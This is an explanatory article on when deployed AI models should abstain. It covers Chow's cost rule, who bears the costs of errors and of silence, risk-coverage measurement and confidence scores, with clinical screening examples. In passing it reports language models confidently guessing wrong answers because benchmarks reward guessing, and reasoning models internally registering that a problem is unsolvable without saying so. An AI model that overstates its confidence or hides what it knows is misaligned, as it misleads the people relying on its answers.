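# When a deployed AI model should decline to answer, and who bears the cost

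## What it means for a model to abstain, and who is affected

A deployed AI model abstains when it gives no usable answer to a case it receives. Its developer can build it to do this when its answer is likely to be wrong. The case is then called a declined case, and what happens to it next is called the fallback. The hospital, bank or school using the model can pass the case to a person, postpone it, or take no further action. Researchers have studied abstention since at least 1970, under names such as the reject option and selective prediction.

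From July 2025, optometrists at an outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia, photographed patients' retinas with a smartphone camera whose software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can end in blindness. The software first checks whether the picture is usable, and abstains if it labels the picture "insufficient". The optometrist then tried up to twice more. If the picture was still unusable, the patient was referred to an eye clinic for an examination through dilated pupils. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 739 referrals, some for unusable images and some for other eye findings. Of those patients, 218 went to the clinic and 521 did not. One of the 218 had retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, and human graders had marked that patient's photographs ungradable.

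### The forms abstention takes

The Monrovia camera rejects a bad picture, but other systems make a prediction and then hide it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, along with a model's scores for three possible causes. When the experimenters withheld a score, the screen read "the model defers to you" for that cause. They could withhold the score for pneumonia, for example, and still show the scores for heart failure and chronic lung disease. Before starting, the clinicians had to confirm that a hidden score gave no information about the patient. The message still changed their treatment decisions, so a policy-maker cannot assume that withholding a prediction is neutral.

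*When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 paper on identifying molecules, points out that a system can hide a prediction but keep it as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to handle separately.

A third possibility is that the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), does this when a patient's record is not similar enough to its stored examples of either patients who developed sepsis or patients who did not. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, report that this happened in roughly 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. They concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest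 splitting the label by cause, so that a record with many missing values, for example, would prompt staff to order more laboratory tests.

Alerts make the problem worse, because when no alert fires, a nurse at the bedside cannot tell why unless the screen shows the reason. The model may have computed a low risk, or it may have set the patient aside as indeterminate. The score may also have come out low by default because so many measurements were missing, which Shashikumar and colleagues warn can create false confidence about a patient with no obvious signs of illness. Strictly, only the patient set aside as indeterminate is a declined case, since a low score is still an answer, even if it is sometimes a bad one.

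Deferral is a kind of abstention in which a named person or team receives the case and must decide it. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which deals with software that predicts how pupils will answer their next question, lists three possible fallbacks: a teacher's review queue, an easier question or a short quiz. Only the queue can count as deferral, and only if a teacher has to clear it. A referral slip is not deferral if nothing happens unless the patient turns up. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. Handing it over is also a fallback, but it is not deferral in this sense because no person has to see the case.

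Chatbots abstain in ordinary sentences, which makes their abstentions harder to count. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether language models recognise questions they cannot answer, counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. A direct answer with no caveat does not count. Language models do not abstain readily. Yang and colleagues found that they tend to overestimate their competence. DeBonis's profile of a pharmacist who studies AI in intensive care, *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* (2026), reports much the same about their default behaviour, though training and other interventions can improve it.

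### Likely errors and forbidden answers

When a chatbot says "I can't help with that", it may be because it would probably get the answer wrong or because a rule forbids the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three reasons to abstain: the question may be unanswerable, the model's confidence in its response may be too low, or the response may conflict with human values. The third reason does not depend on accuracy. A chatbot whose operator bans advice on drug doses will decline a question about paracetamol even if it would get the dose right every time.

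The main subject here is a model declining to answer because its answer may be wrong. Refusals required by a rule are covered when the rule concerns medical or legal advice, because the two reasons for refusing are hard to separate there. A ban on legal advice may exist partly because the advice could be bad, and the user can't tell which reason led to the refusal.

### Coverage, risk and confidence

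Most systems that abstain when they are likely to be wrong work the same way. The model makes a prediction f(x) for a case x, and the system gives it a confidence score κ(x), which is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Someone sets a threshold τ. The system answers when κ(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise.

Suppose that, out of n cases, the system answers a(τ) of them and gets e(τ) of those answers wrong. Then:

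coverage = a(τ) / n

selective risk = e(τ) / a(τ)

Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer. Selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases only; where some mistakes are worse than others, the average loss on those cases takes its place. Take an invented model that reads ten eye photographs as diseased or healthy:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
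| Confidence score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With τ at 0.50, the system answers all ten cases and gets three wrong, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. At 0.70 it answers seven and gets one wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is about 14%. At 0.90 it answers four, all correctly. Plotting selective risk against coverage as τ changes gives the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk need not fall steadily as τ rises. At 0.85 the system answers five cases and gets one wrong, so selective risk is 20%, higher than at 0.70. The stricter threshold excludes two correct answers but keeps case 5, a confident mistake. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that performance depends on how well the score ranks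 cases by their chance of being right.

Selective risk leaves out the declined cases. At τ = 0.70 there are three, and either somebody else decides each one or it goes undecided. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image models, states that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it".

The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) classified 68.3% of gastrointestinal images correctly in one difficult test. When it answered only the quarter it was most confident about, it was right on 85.2% of those images. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the model caught only 61% of the abnormalities in that quarter. Most of the abnormalities it had not found were in the other three quarters, which had to go to experts.

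A model's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right. Formally, P(f(x) is correct | κ(x) = p) = p, so eight in ten of the cases scored 0.8 are correct. The ten scores in the table average 0.79 and the model got seven right, so it appears overconfident by nine percentage points, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Subtracting 0.09 from every score would make the average match the model's accuracy without changing the ranking of the cases, so the risk-coverage curve would stay the same.

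A badly calibrated model can still abstain well if someone picks the confidence threshold by looking at results. But a rule such as "answer only if more than 50% sure" can fail if people take the model's stated confidence at face value. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), the language model, which advised on stopping medicines, never gave a confidence below 54%, even when it was wrong, so that rule would have let it answer every question.

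### Hard cases and unfamiliar ones

A low confidence score does not show why the model is unsure. *ELC* (2026) briefly describes the usual division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as blur in a photograph, and further training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more information can in principle reduce it. For example, a model may be unsure about a sharp photograph because it shows a condition absent from the training data.

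Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues (2023), in *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map*, describe a simple test for each of two reasons to abstain. If the highest class probability falls below a threshold, the case may belong to no known class. If the top two probabilities are too close together, the case lies where two classes overlap. For example, if a model scores three tumour subtypes separately, scores of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 would suggest a tumour unlike any of them, while 0.81, 0.79 and 0.04 would suggest one between the first two.

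Conformal predictors return a set of possible outcomes, designed to keep errors within a chosen rate. The one in *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* can return one course for a patient (rapid death, persistent illness or recovery), several, or none. A related model, in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, flags the patient for a clinician when it returns several outcomes, because that result suggests there is too little information to tell survivors from non-survivors.

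Hard cases and unfamiliar cases need different remedies. For developers deciding what data to buy, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labelled training examples where epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each case where aleatoric uncertainty dominates. The same reasoning applies to fallbacks. A hard case needs new information, such as a second photograph or another blood test, and a specialist who gets only the old information may be no better placed than the model. In Monrovia, the human graders worked from the same photographs as the software, and only an examination through a dilated pupil found the extra case. An unfamiliar case needs somebody who has seen others like it, and the developer should be told about it.

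The division is less clean than this suggests. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, and its ambiguity category includes cases where the model has the wrong form for the problem, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The error then comes from the model rather than noise in the data, yet more examples will not fix it. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label also mixes the two kinds, since it covers both unusual patients and records with too much missing data.

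The split also doesn't help much in deciding whether to answer. In tests on a standard forest-cover dataset, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that abstaining based on total uncertainty worked better than abstaining based on either kind alone, and *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) found the same at low and medium coverage. A sensible policy would probably use total uncertainty to decide whether the system answers, and the split to decide where a declined case goes.

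### Who bears the cost

Four parties have a stake in when a model abstains. The developer builds the model, and the deployer (a hospital, court, bank or firm) puts it to use. A professional, such as a nurse or lawyer, works with its output. The decision is about a fourth party, such as a patient or client, who may never learn that the model had a threshold for abstaining.

Wrong and missing answers can both expose these people to expense, delay, extra work, harm or legal action, but they affect different people in different ways. A wrong "healthy" result harms the patient and may lead to a legal claim against any of the others. A missing answer usually causes extra work and delay first. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied eye screening in eleven Thai clinics, where the system rejected more than a fifth of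 the images. MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses lost time retaking photographs and patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hardest for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work.

Delay becomes harm when the patient never makes the second visit. In *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed 159 older people in Punjab whom AI screening had referred to hospital for suspected disease or ungradable images, and only 23 went. The referrals took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, but money and logistics were among the reasons people gave for not going.

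A deployer that provides a fallback pays for the specialist's hours, the second appointment, and the staff who follow up with patients who miss it. If the deployer provides no fallback, the patient bears that cost, and it does not appear in the deployer's accounts.

Legal liability is the hardest burden to assign in advance. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening product, takes on contractual liability in place of the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls this arrangement exceptional. Such a company is liable for wrong results but perhaps not for missed appointments, which gives it a reason to set a high confidence threshold for giving a result. If the threshold is too high, though, the system will turn away too many patients and clinics will stop buying it.

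## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and of silence

Raising a model's threshold removes some of its errors but leaves more cases unanswered. Whoever sets the threshold has to compare the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of no answer. The engineer C. K. Chow proposed the usual method in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then worked out the tradeoff between errors and declined cases.

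### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and silence costs S. The unit can be pounds, days of delay or anything else, as long as it is the same for both. If the model's answer to a case has a probability r of being wrong, answering costs rW on average. Silence costs S. Answering is therefore cheaper when rW < S, which is the same as:

r < S / W

If a wrong answer costs W = 100 and declining costs S = 5, the model should answer when the chance of error is below 5%. At a 3% chance of error, answering costs 3 on average, compared with 5 for declining. At 8%, answering costs 8 on average, so the model should decline. If the confidence scores are calibrated, the confidence threshold for answering is τ = 1 − S/W, or 0.95 here. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 1,000 and 50 would give the same result.

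When there are only two possible answers, the model's better guess is wrong at most half the time, so it should never abstain if silence costs at least half as much as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-answer example in which an error costs 1 and silence costs 0.2. The model answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so the probabilities need to be accurate only near the cut-offs.

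Confidence scores do need to be accurate near the threshold, though. If an overconfident model is wrong on 10% of the cases it scores at 0.95, each of those answers costs 10 on average, while silence would have cost 5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

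### When some errors cost more than others

A screening test can make two kinds of mistake, and they rarely cost the same. Suppose that missing a disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and silence costs 4. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the expected costs are:

| Model's response | Expected cost | Cheaper than silence when |
|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 100p | p < 0.04 |
| "Diseased" | 10(1 − p) | p > 0.60 |
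| Silence | 4 | |

The model should abstain when p is between 0.04 and 0.60. At p = 0.10 it assigns a 90% probability to the patient being healthy, but it should still abstain because answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 10. At p = 0.65 it should report disease, even though it will be wrong 35% of the time, because the low cost of a false alarm keeps the expected cost to 3.5. A single confidence threshold can't produce both decisions, because the model's confidence is higher for the answer it should withhold than for the one it should give.

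If abstaining costs more than about 9.1, the model should always answer. A model that had to answer every case would switch from "healthy" to "diseased" at p = 0.09, where either answer costs about 9.1, and no other case costs more to answer.

Many systems instead abstain when the predicted probability falls in a band centred on 0.5. *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making* (Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider, 2021) argues that such a band suits medical data poorly, because the sick and the healthy are seldom equally common. Its method searches for the best centre of the band as well as the best width.

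Withholding an answer also loses something useful if the answer was right, but prevents harm if it was wrong. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each of the four outcomes its own value. If A is the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it, and B is the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it, the model should answer when its confidence is above B / (A + B). In the first example, A is 5 and B is 95, which gives 0.95 again.

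### Whose costs go into the formula

Chow's rule minimizes expected cost only for the parties whose costs it includes. Suppose again that W = 100 and S = 5, and that the deployer bears all of W, perhaps because the law makes it liable for errors, but only 1 of the 5 units of S. Patients bear the other 4 in travel, lost wages and delay. The deployer's own limit is then 1/100, so it declines every case with more than a 1% chance of error.

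Take a case with a 3% chance of error. Answering costs 3 on average, and the deployer bears all of it. Silence costs 5, of which the deployer bears 1. The deployer therefore chooses silence, which reduces its own expected cost by 2 and leaves the patient with a cost of 4.

A deployer can answer too often, too. Suppose it bears only 10 of the 100 units of W, because few people who get a wrong answer trace it back, and all 5 units of S, because its own staff handle the declined cases. Its limit is now 5/10, so it answers anything with up to a 50% chance of error. On a case with a 30% chance of error, answering costs 30 on average, of which the deployer bears 3 and other people bear 27. Declining would cost only 5, but the deployer would bear all of it, so it answers and saves itself 2.

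| What the deployer pays | Of W | Of S | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Errors, but little of silence | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Silence, but little of errors | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| A tenth of each | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |

The last row shows that a deployer can bear very little of either cost and still have the right incentive, as long as it bears the same share of both. In general, a deployer that bears a share a of W and a share b of S has a limit of (b/a) × S/W. Someone judging a policy should therefore ask who bears the cost of each kind of failure before looking at the threshold.

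### How the fallback changes the cost of silence

The cost of silence depends mostly on what happens to the declined case, so the same model can need different thresholds in two clinics. Suppose that a share q of referred patients attend, that a visit costs v, and that a patient who never gets a decision suffers an average harm of h. Then:

S = qv + (1 − q)h

With W = 100, v = 4 and h = 20, S is 4.8 and the limit is about 5% where a specialist works next door and 95% of patients attend. Where patients have to travel and 30% attend, roughly the share in Monrovia, S is 15.2 and the limit is about 15%. Where there is no specialist, S is 20 and the limit is 20%.

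These figures are invented, but in general a model should answer riskier cases when the fallback is worse. Patients far from a specialist will therefore get more wrong answers even if the clinic sets its threshold perfectly. The clinic can reduce these errors by improving the fallback. Raising attendance from 30% to 95% would save 10.4 units per declined case, so transport that achieved this would be worth paying for if it cost less than that per case.

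Specialists also make mistakes, and the cost of silence, S, should include the cost of those mistakes. If the specialist is wrong on 4% of declined cases and each error costs 100, that adds 4 to S. A long queue adds more, which matters when staff are limited.

The fallback can also be another model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied language models that can abandon a maths problem partway through. A right final answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the fallback has a fixed value in between. A small added network repeatedly estimates the chance that the model will finish correctly, and the system stops when the estimate falls below the fallback's value, so a fallback worth 0.6 sets the threshold at 60%. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it had to answer them all. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, Phi-3 got 64% of the rest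 right.

Costs can also vary between patients in the same clinic. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of silence c(x) that depends on the case x, so each case has its own threshold. A hospital could then set a higher cost of silence for a patient who has already missed two appointments.

### Why language models guess

Language models often state false things confidently, which researchers call hallucinating. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this persists partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. In Chow's terms, these tests penalize abstaining as much as an error, so a model never scores higher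 on average by abstaining.

Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state this in the question. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when the chance p of being right exceeds the threshold t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. This rule is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below the ratio of these losses, 1 − t.

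The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 per error it scores −56 per hundred questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

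They also tested a simple safeguard on four of the best models available in early 2026: the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On ordinary questions, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer aiming for accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule and the model could guess freely if errors carried no penalty, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty level.

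The models knew the rule but did not follow it well. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Whether tests and training have changed

Some newer tests do penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and reported that all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites the argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis now reports a net score that is zero when right and wrong answers are equal in number, which means a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the test among its measures of factual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic used the same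 +1 and −1 scoring in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a stricter penalty to products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It subtracts 4 points per error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The evaluators did not tell the products about the penalty because they wanted to measure how often each one abstains as sold. Withholding it is closer to ordinary use, where people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question.

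The best-known tests have changed much less. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though perhaps less than for an answer containing errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same complaint about four long-standing tests, including the school maths test GSM8K. Developers also use GSM8K to train models, rewarding a reply only if it contains the right number. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, warned that adding a few new tests would not be enough while the main scoreboards still rewarded guessing, but that is mostly what has happened so far. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led a general index of AI performance even though it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

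Researchers have started to train models to account for how bad an error is, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues gave their models +1 for a correct choice between solving a problem and handing it over, and −1 for a wrong choice. This reward treats a needless handover and a failed attempt as equally bad, so the formula above gives a threshold of 50%. A hospital where failed attempts are far worse than needless handovers would need a different reward.

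Rewarding a model for reporting its confidence accurately can also backfire. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared many such rewards. Under two standard ones, a model that had been right 9% of the time ended up with no right answers, yet its calibration was almost perfect because it reported almost no confidence. Other rewards raised accuracy to between 18% and 20% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 51 percentage points to about 15.

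*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether a deployer can set the threshold by writing it into the model's instructions, without training. The tests covered twelve versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold still had little effect.

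Large models may do better, since those that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. For small models, at least, it is safer to get a confidence score from the model and apply the threshold in separate software. A stricter threshold can then never produce more answers, but somebody still has to calibrate the scores on the kind of question the model will be asked. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the separate 75% threshold did worse than the "I abstain" instruction.

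### If nobody can agree on the costs

One objection is that nobody can put a number on the harm of blindness or a wrongful eviction. Kalai and colleagues themselves call it impractical to base penalties on real harms, which depend on the problem, the application and the users, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. That is reasonable for a test, which only has to measure whether a model adjusts to the stated penalty, but a clinic has to defend the threshold it chose.

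Any threshold for declining implies a judgement about how bad an error is compared with silence, even if nobody states it. A clinic that answers whenever the chance of error is below 5% is treating an error as 20 times as bad as silence. Gandouz and colleagues point out that, without stated preferences, many combinations of accuracy and coverage (the share of cases answered) count as equally good. They chose among them by multiplying a measure of accuracy by coverage. On one set of prostate cancer data, their method with a band centred on 0.5 declined to answer for 14% of patients. The multiplication implies that a 1% fall in coverage is acceptable if accuracy rises by slightly more than 1%, and no patient had a say in that trade-off.

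The two failures are also easier to compare when they lead to the same harm. An eye clinic can measure both wrong "healthy" results and missed referrals by how many patients lose their sight as a result, without converting either into money.

Where people still can't agree on costs, a deployer can set an error ceiling instead. For example, it might have the system answer as many cases as possible while keeping wrong answers to at most 2% of those it gives. This rule is easy to explain and check, but an average can hide risky answers. Suppose a system answers 90 cases with a 1% chance of error and 10 cases with a 10% chance. Its selective risk is 1.9%, which is within the ceiling, yet each of those ten answers has twice the 5% risk allowed in the first example. A second limit on the risk of any single answer would prevent this.

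Chow showed how a limit on the chance of error in each answer relates to the overall error rate. If a deployer raises its limit from 4% to 5%, each newly answered case has a 4% to 5% chance of error, so 200 such cases should add 8 to 10 errors. The deployer can make this estimate before it knows the right answers, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

A sensitivity analysis can show how much the disagreement matters by trying a range of values for how bad an error is compared with silence. If some doctors think an error is 10 times as bad as silence and others think 50 times, their limits on the risk of error are 10% and 2%. Out of 1,000 cases, perhaps 850 have a risk below 2% and 90 have a risk above 10%. The doctors agree on those and need to argue only about the remaining 60.

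The range of possible penalties for errors can also affect which confidence score a deployer should buy. Subramani and colleagues compared scores across all thresholds, rating each from 0 to 1 by how useful its decisions were. On a large multiple-choice test, the models' own raw confidence was rated 0.90 when the penalty for errors was low and 0.54 when it was high. A score based on the models' internal activity was rated 0.91 and 0.80. A deployer that expects a low penalty has little reason to pay for the internal-activity score, but one that is unsure probably should.

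A deployer can also ask the people affected. Patients may not be able to give a useful answer in money, but they can say how many unnecessary second visits would be as bad as one missed disease. An answer of 20 gives a limit of 5% on the chance of a miss. Doctors shouldn't answer for them, since doctors don't lose a day's pay when the model abstains. Patients will disagree with each other. Someone who lives beside the hospital might say 50, and someone who has to close a market stall for the day might say 10. Their limits would be 2% and 10%, and software that allows a different threshold for each case could use both.

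## Measuring how well a model knows when to stay silent

A confidence threshold is useful only if the model's mistakes tend to get lower confidence scores than its correct answers. If they don't, a stricter threshold discards answers roughly at random, so coverage falls and the error rate stays about the same. Developers check this by running the model on cases with known answers and plotting the risk-coverage curve.

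### Drawing the curve and reading it

Take the invented model that read ten eye photographs. Sort the photographs by confidence score, highest first. Then suppose the system answers only the top case, then the top two, and so on down to all ten:

| Cases answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
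| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

Plotting the bottom row against coverage gives the curve. The area under it (AURC) is roughly its average height, which here is the average of the ten risks, 0.128. Lower is better. A perfect score would have ranked the three errors last, giving an AURC of 0.065, and a random order would give about 0.30, the model's overall error rate. This score achieves nearly three quarters of the possible improvement over random order.

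AURC also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes, so it can be low even when the score ranks cases poorly. The way it is calculated also varies. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) starts the curve at 100% risk and zero coverage and joins the points with straight lines, which would give 0.163 for the ten photographs. The difference is small with thousands of cases, but it is safer to compare only AURCs from the same evaluation.

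Most buyers need a single point on the curve. A clinic whose specialists can review 20% of cases should ask for the risk at 80% coverage, which is 25% here. A clinic with an error ceiling should ask for the coverage at that ceiling, which is 70% for a ceiling of 20% and 40% for a ceiling of 10%. AURC averages over every threshold, including ones neither clinic would use.

These measures can favour different products. Phalod compared confidence scores for small open language models on multiple-choice questions. One score was the summed likelihood, the probability the model gives to the full text of its answer. Another was self-verification, in which the model is asked whether its answer is correct and the score is the probability it gives to "True". These are the results for a model called Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

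| | Summed likelihood | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| Error at 80% coverage | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Error at 50% coverage | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Coverage at 10% error | 33.4% | 46.3% |

Self-verification has the better AURC and is the better choice for a buyer with a 10% error ceiling, but a buyer who has to answer 80% of questions should choose summed likelihood, which also avoids a second run of the model. Part of the gap may come from the answers themselves, because Phalod used a slightly different rule to pick the answers that self-verification checked.

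### What an average can hide

None of these measures shows which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, for example, tested a gastrointestinal model on 5,909 images whose resolution differed from that of the training images. When the model answered only for the quarter of images it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Specificity, the share of normal images it called normal, rose from 0.845 to 0.985, but sensitivity, the share of abnormal images it caught, rose only from 0.461 to 0.611.

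The reported rates imply that about 525 of the 1,477 answered images were abnormal, and that the model called about 204 of those normal and raised only about 14 false alarms. Roughly four in five abnormal images were among the 4,432 declined cases, which an expert would see, but nobody would have reviewed the 204 abnormal images that the model called normal.

The paper concludes that abstention reliably picks out confidently normal cases. That seems too favorable, because about 18% of the model's confident "normal" results were wrong, compared with about 4% of its "abnormal" results. However, about 42% of the test images were abnormal, and a smaller share of "normal" results would be wrong in a clinic with fewer sick patients.

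With the invented screening costs used earlier (100 for a missed disease, 10 for a false alarm and 4 for silence), a "normal" result from this model would cost 18 on average and an "abnormal" result about 0.4, so the clinic should let the system report abnormalities and send everything else to a person, even though overall accuracy at 25% coverage looks respectable. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity at the coverage it plans to use, as well as the average.

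The model's confidence was lowest for mild ulcerative colitis, which experts also grade inconsistently, and highest for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. Reviewers would therefore receive a harder mix of cases than the clinic's overall caseload.

### Where the confidence score comes from

For a model that chooses from a fixed list, the simplest score is the highest class probability. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, citing Chow, that no other score does better if the probabilities are calibrated. They add that this rarely helps with free text. A caption can be worded in endless ways, so the probability can't be divided among a complete list of options.

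An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Suppose five networks give a disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, which signals doubt that the first network alone would have hidden. The endoscopy study scored each image by the entropy of the average probability p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.97 at p = 0.6 and 0.47 at p = 0.9. At 25% coverage, the five-network ensemble reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for a single network's highest probability, which is a small gain for running five networks.

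The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. Phalod notes that the reliability of this stated confidence depends heavily on how the question is worded. It can be very unreliable, as with the medicines adviser that never gave a figure below 54%.

In self-verification, the model only judges whether its answer is true or false. On ARC-Challenge, using this judgement instead of the likelihood averaged over the answer's words cut Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271. The gain was half as large on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where error fell from 0.444 to 0.395. Summed likelihood had a lower error on TruthfulQA than self-verification, at 0.375.

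Self-verification can also do worse than chance. In Phalod's test of the small model TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher self-verification score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish that.

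Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this after grouping answers that mean the same thing, so "Vienna" and "the Austrian capital" count as one answer. The repeated runs take more compute, and the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Davidov and colleagues built one that adds only about 10,000 parameters to a model with billions. On olympiad maths problems, the larger of their two models got 43% right when it had to answer everything. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, accuracy on the rest was 91% with the probe and 75% with the best alternative.

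Probes may work partly because the activations contain information missing from the written answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) had registered that a problem was unsolvable, although they did not say so in their answers. To build a probe, a developer needs answers marked right or wrong and access to the activations. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have that access.

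### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a language model to abstain on its own. One method, TruthRL, gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with using a threshold on three open models and three sets of factual questions.

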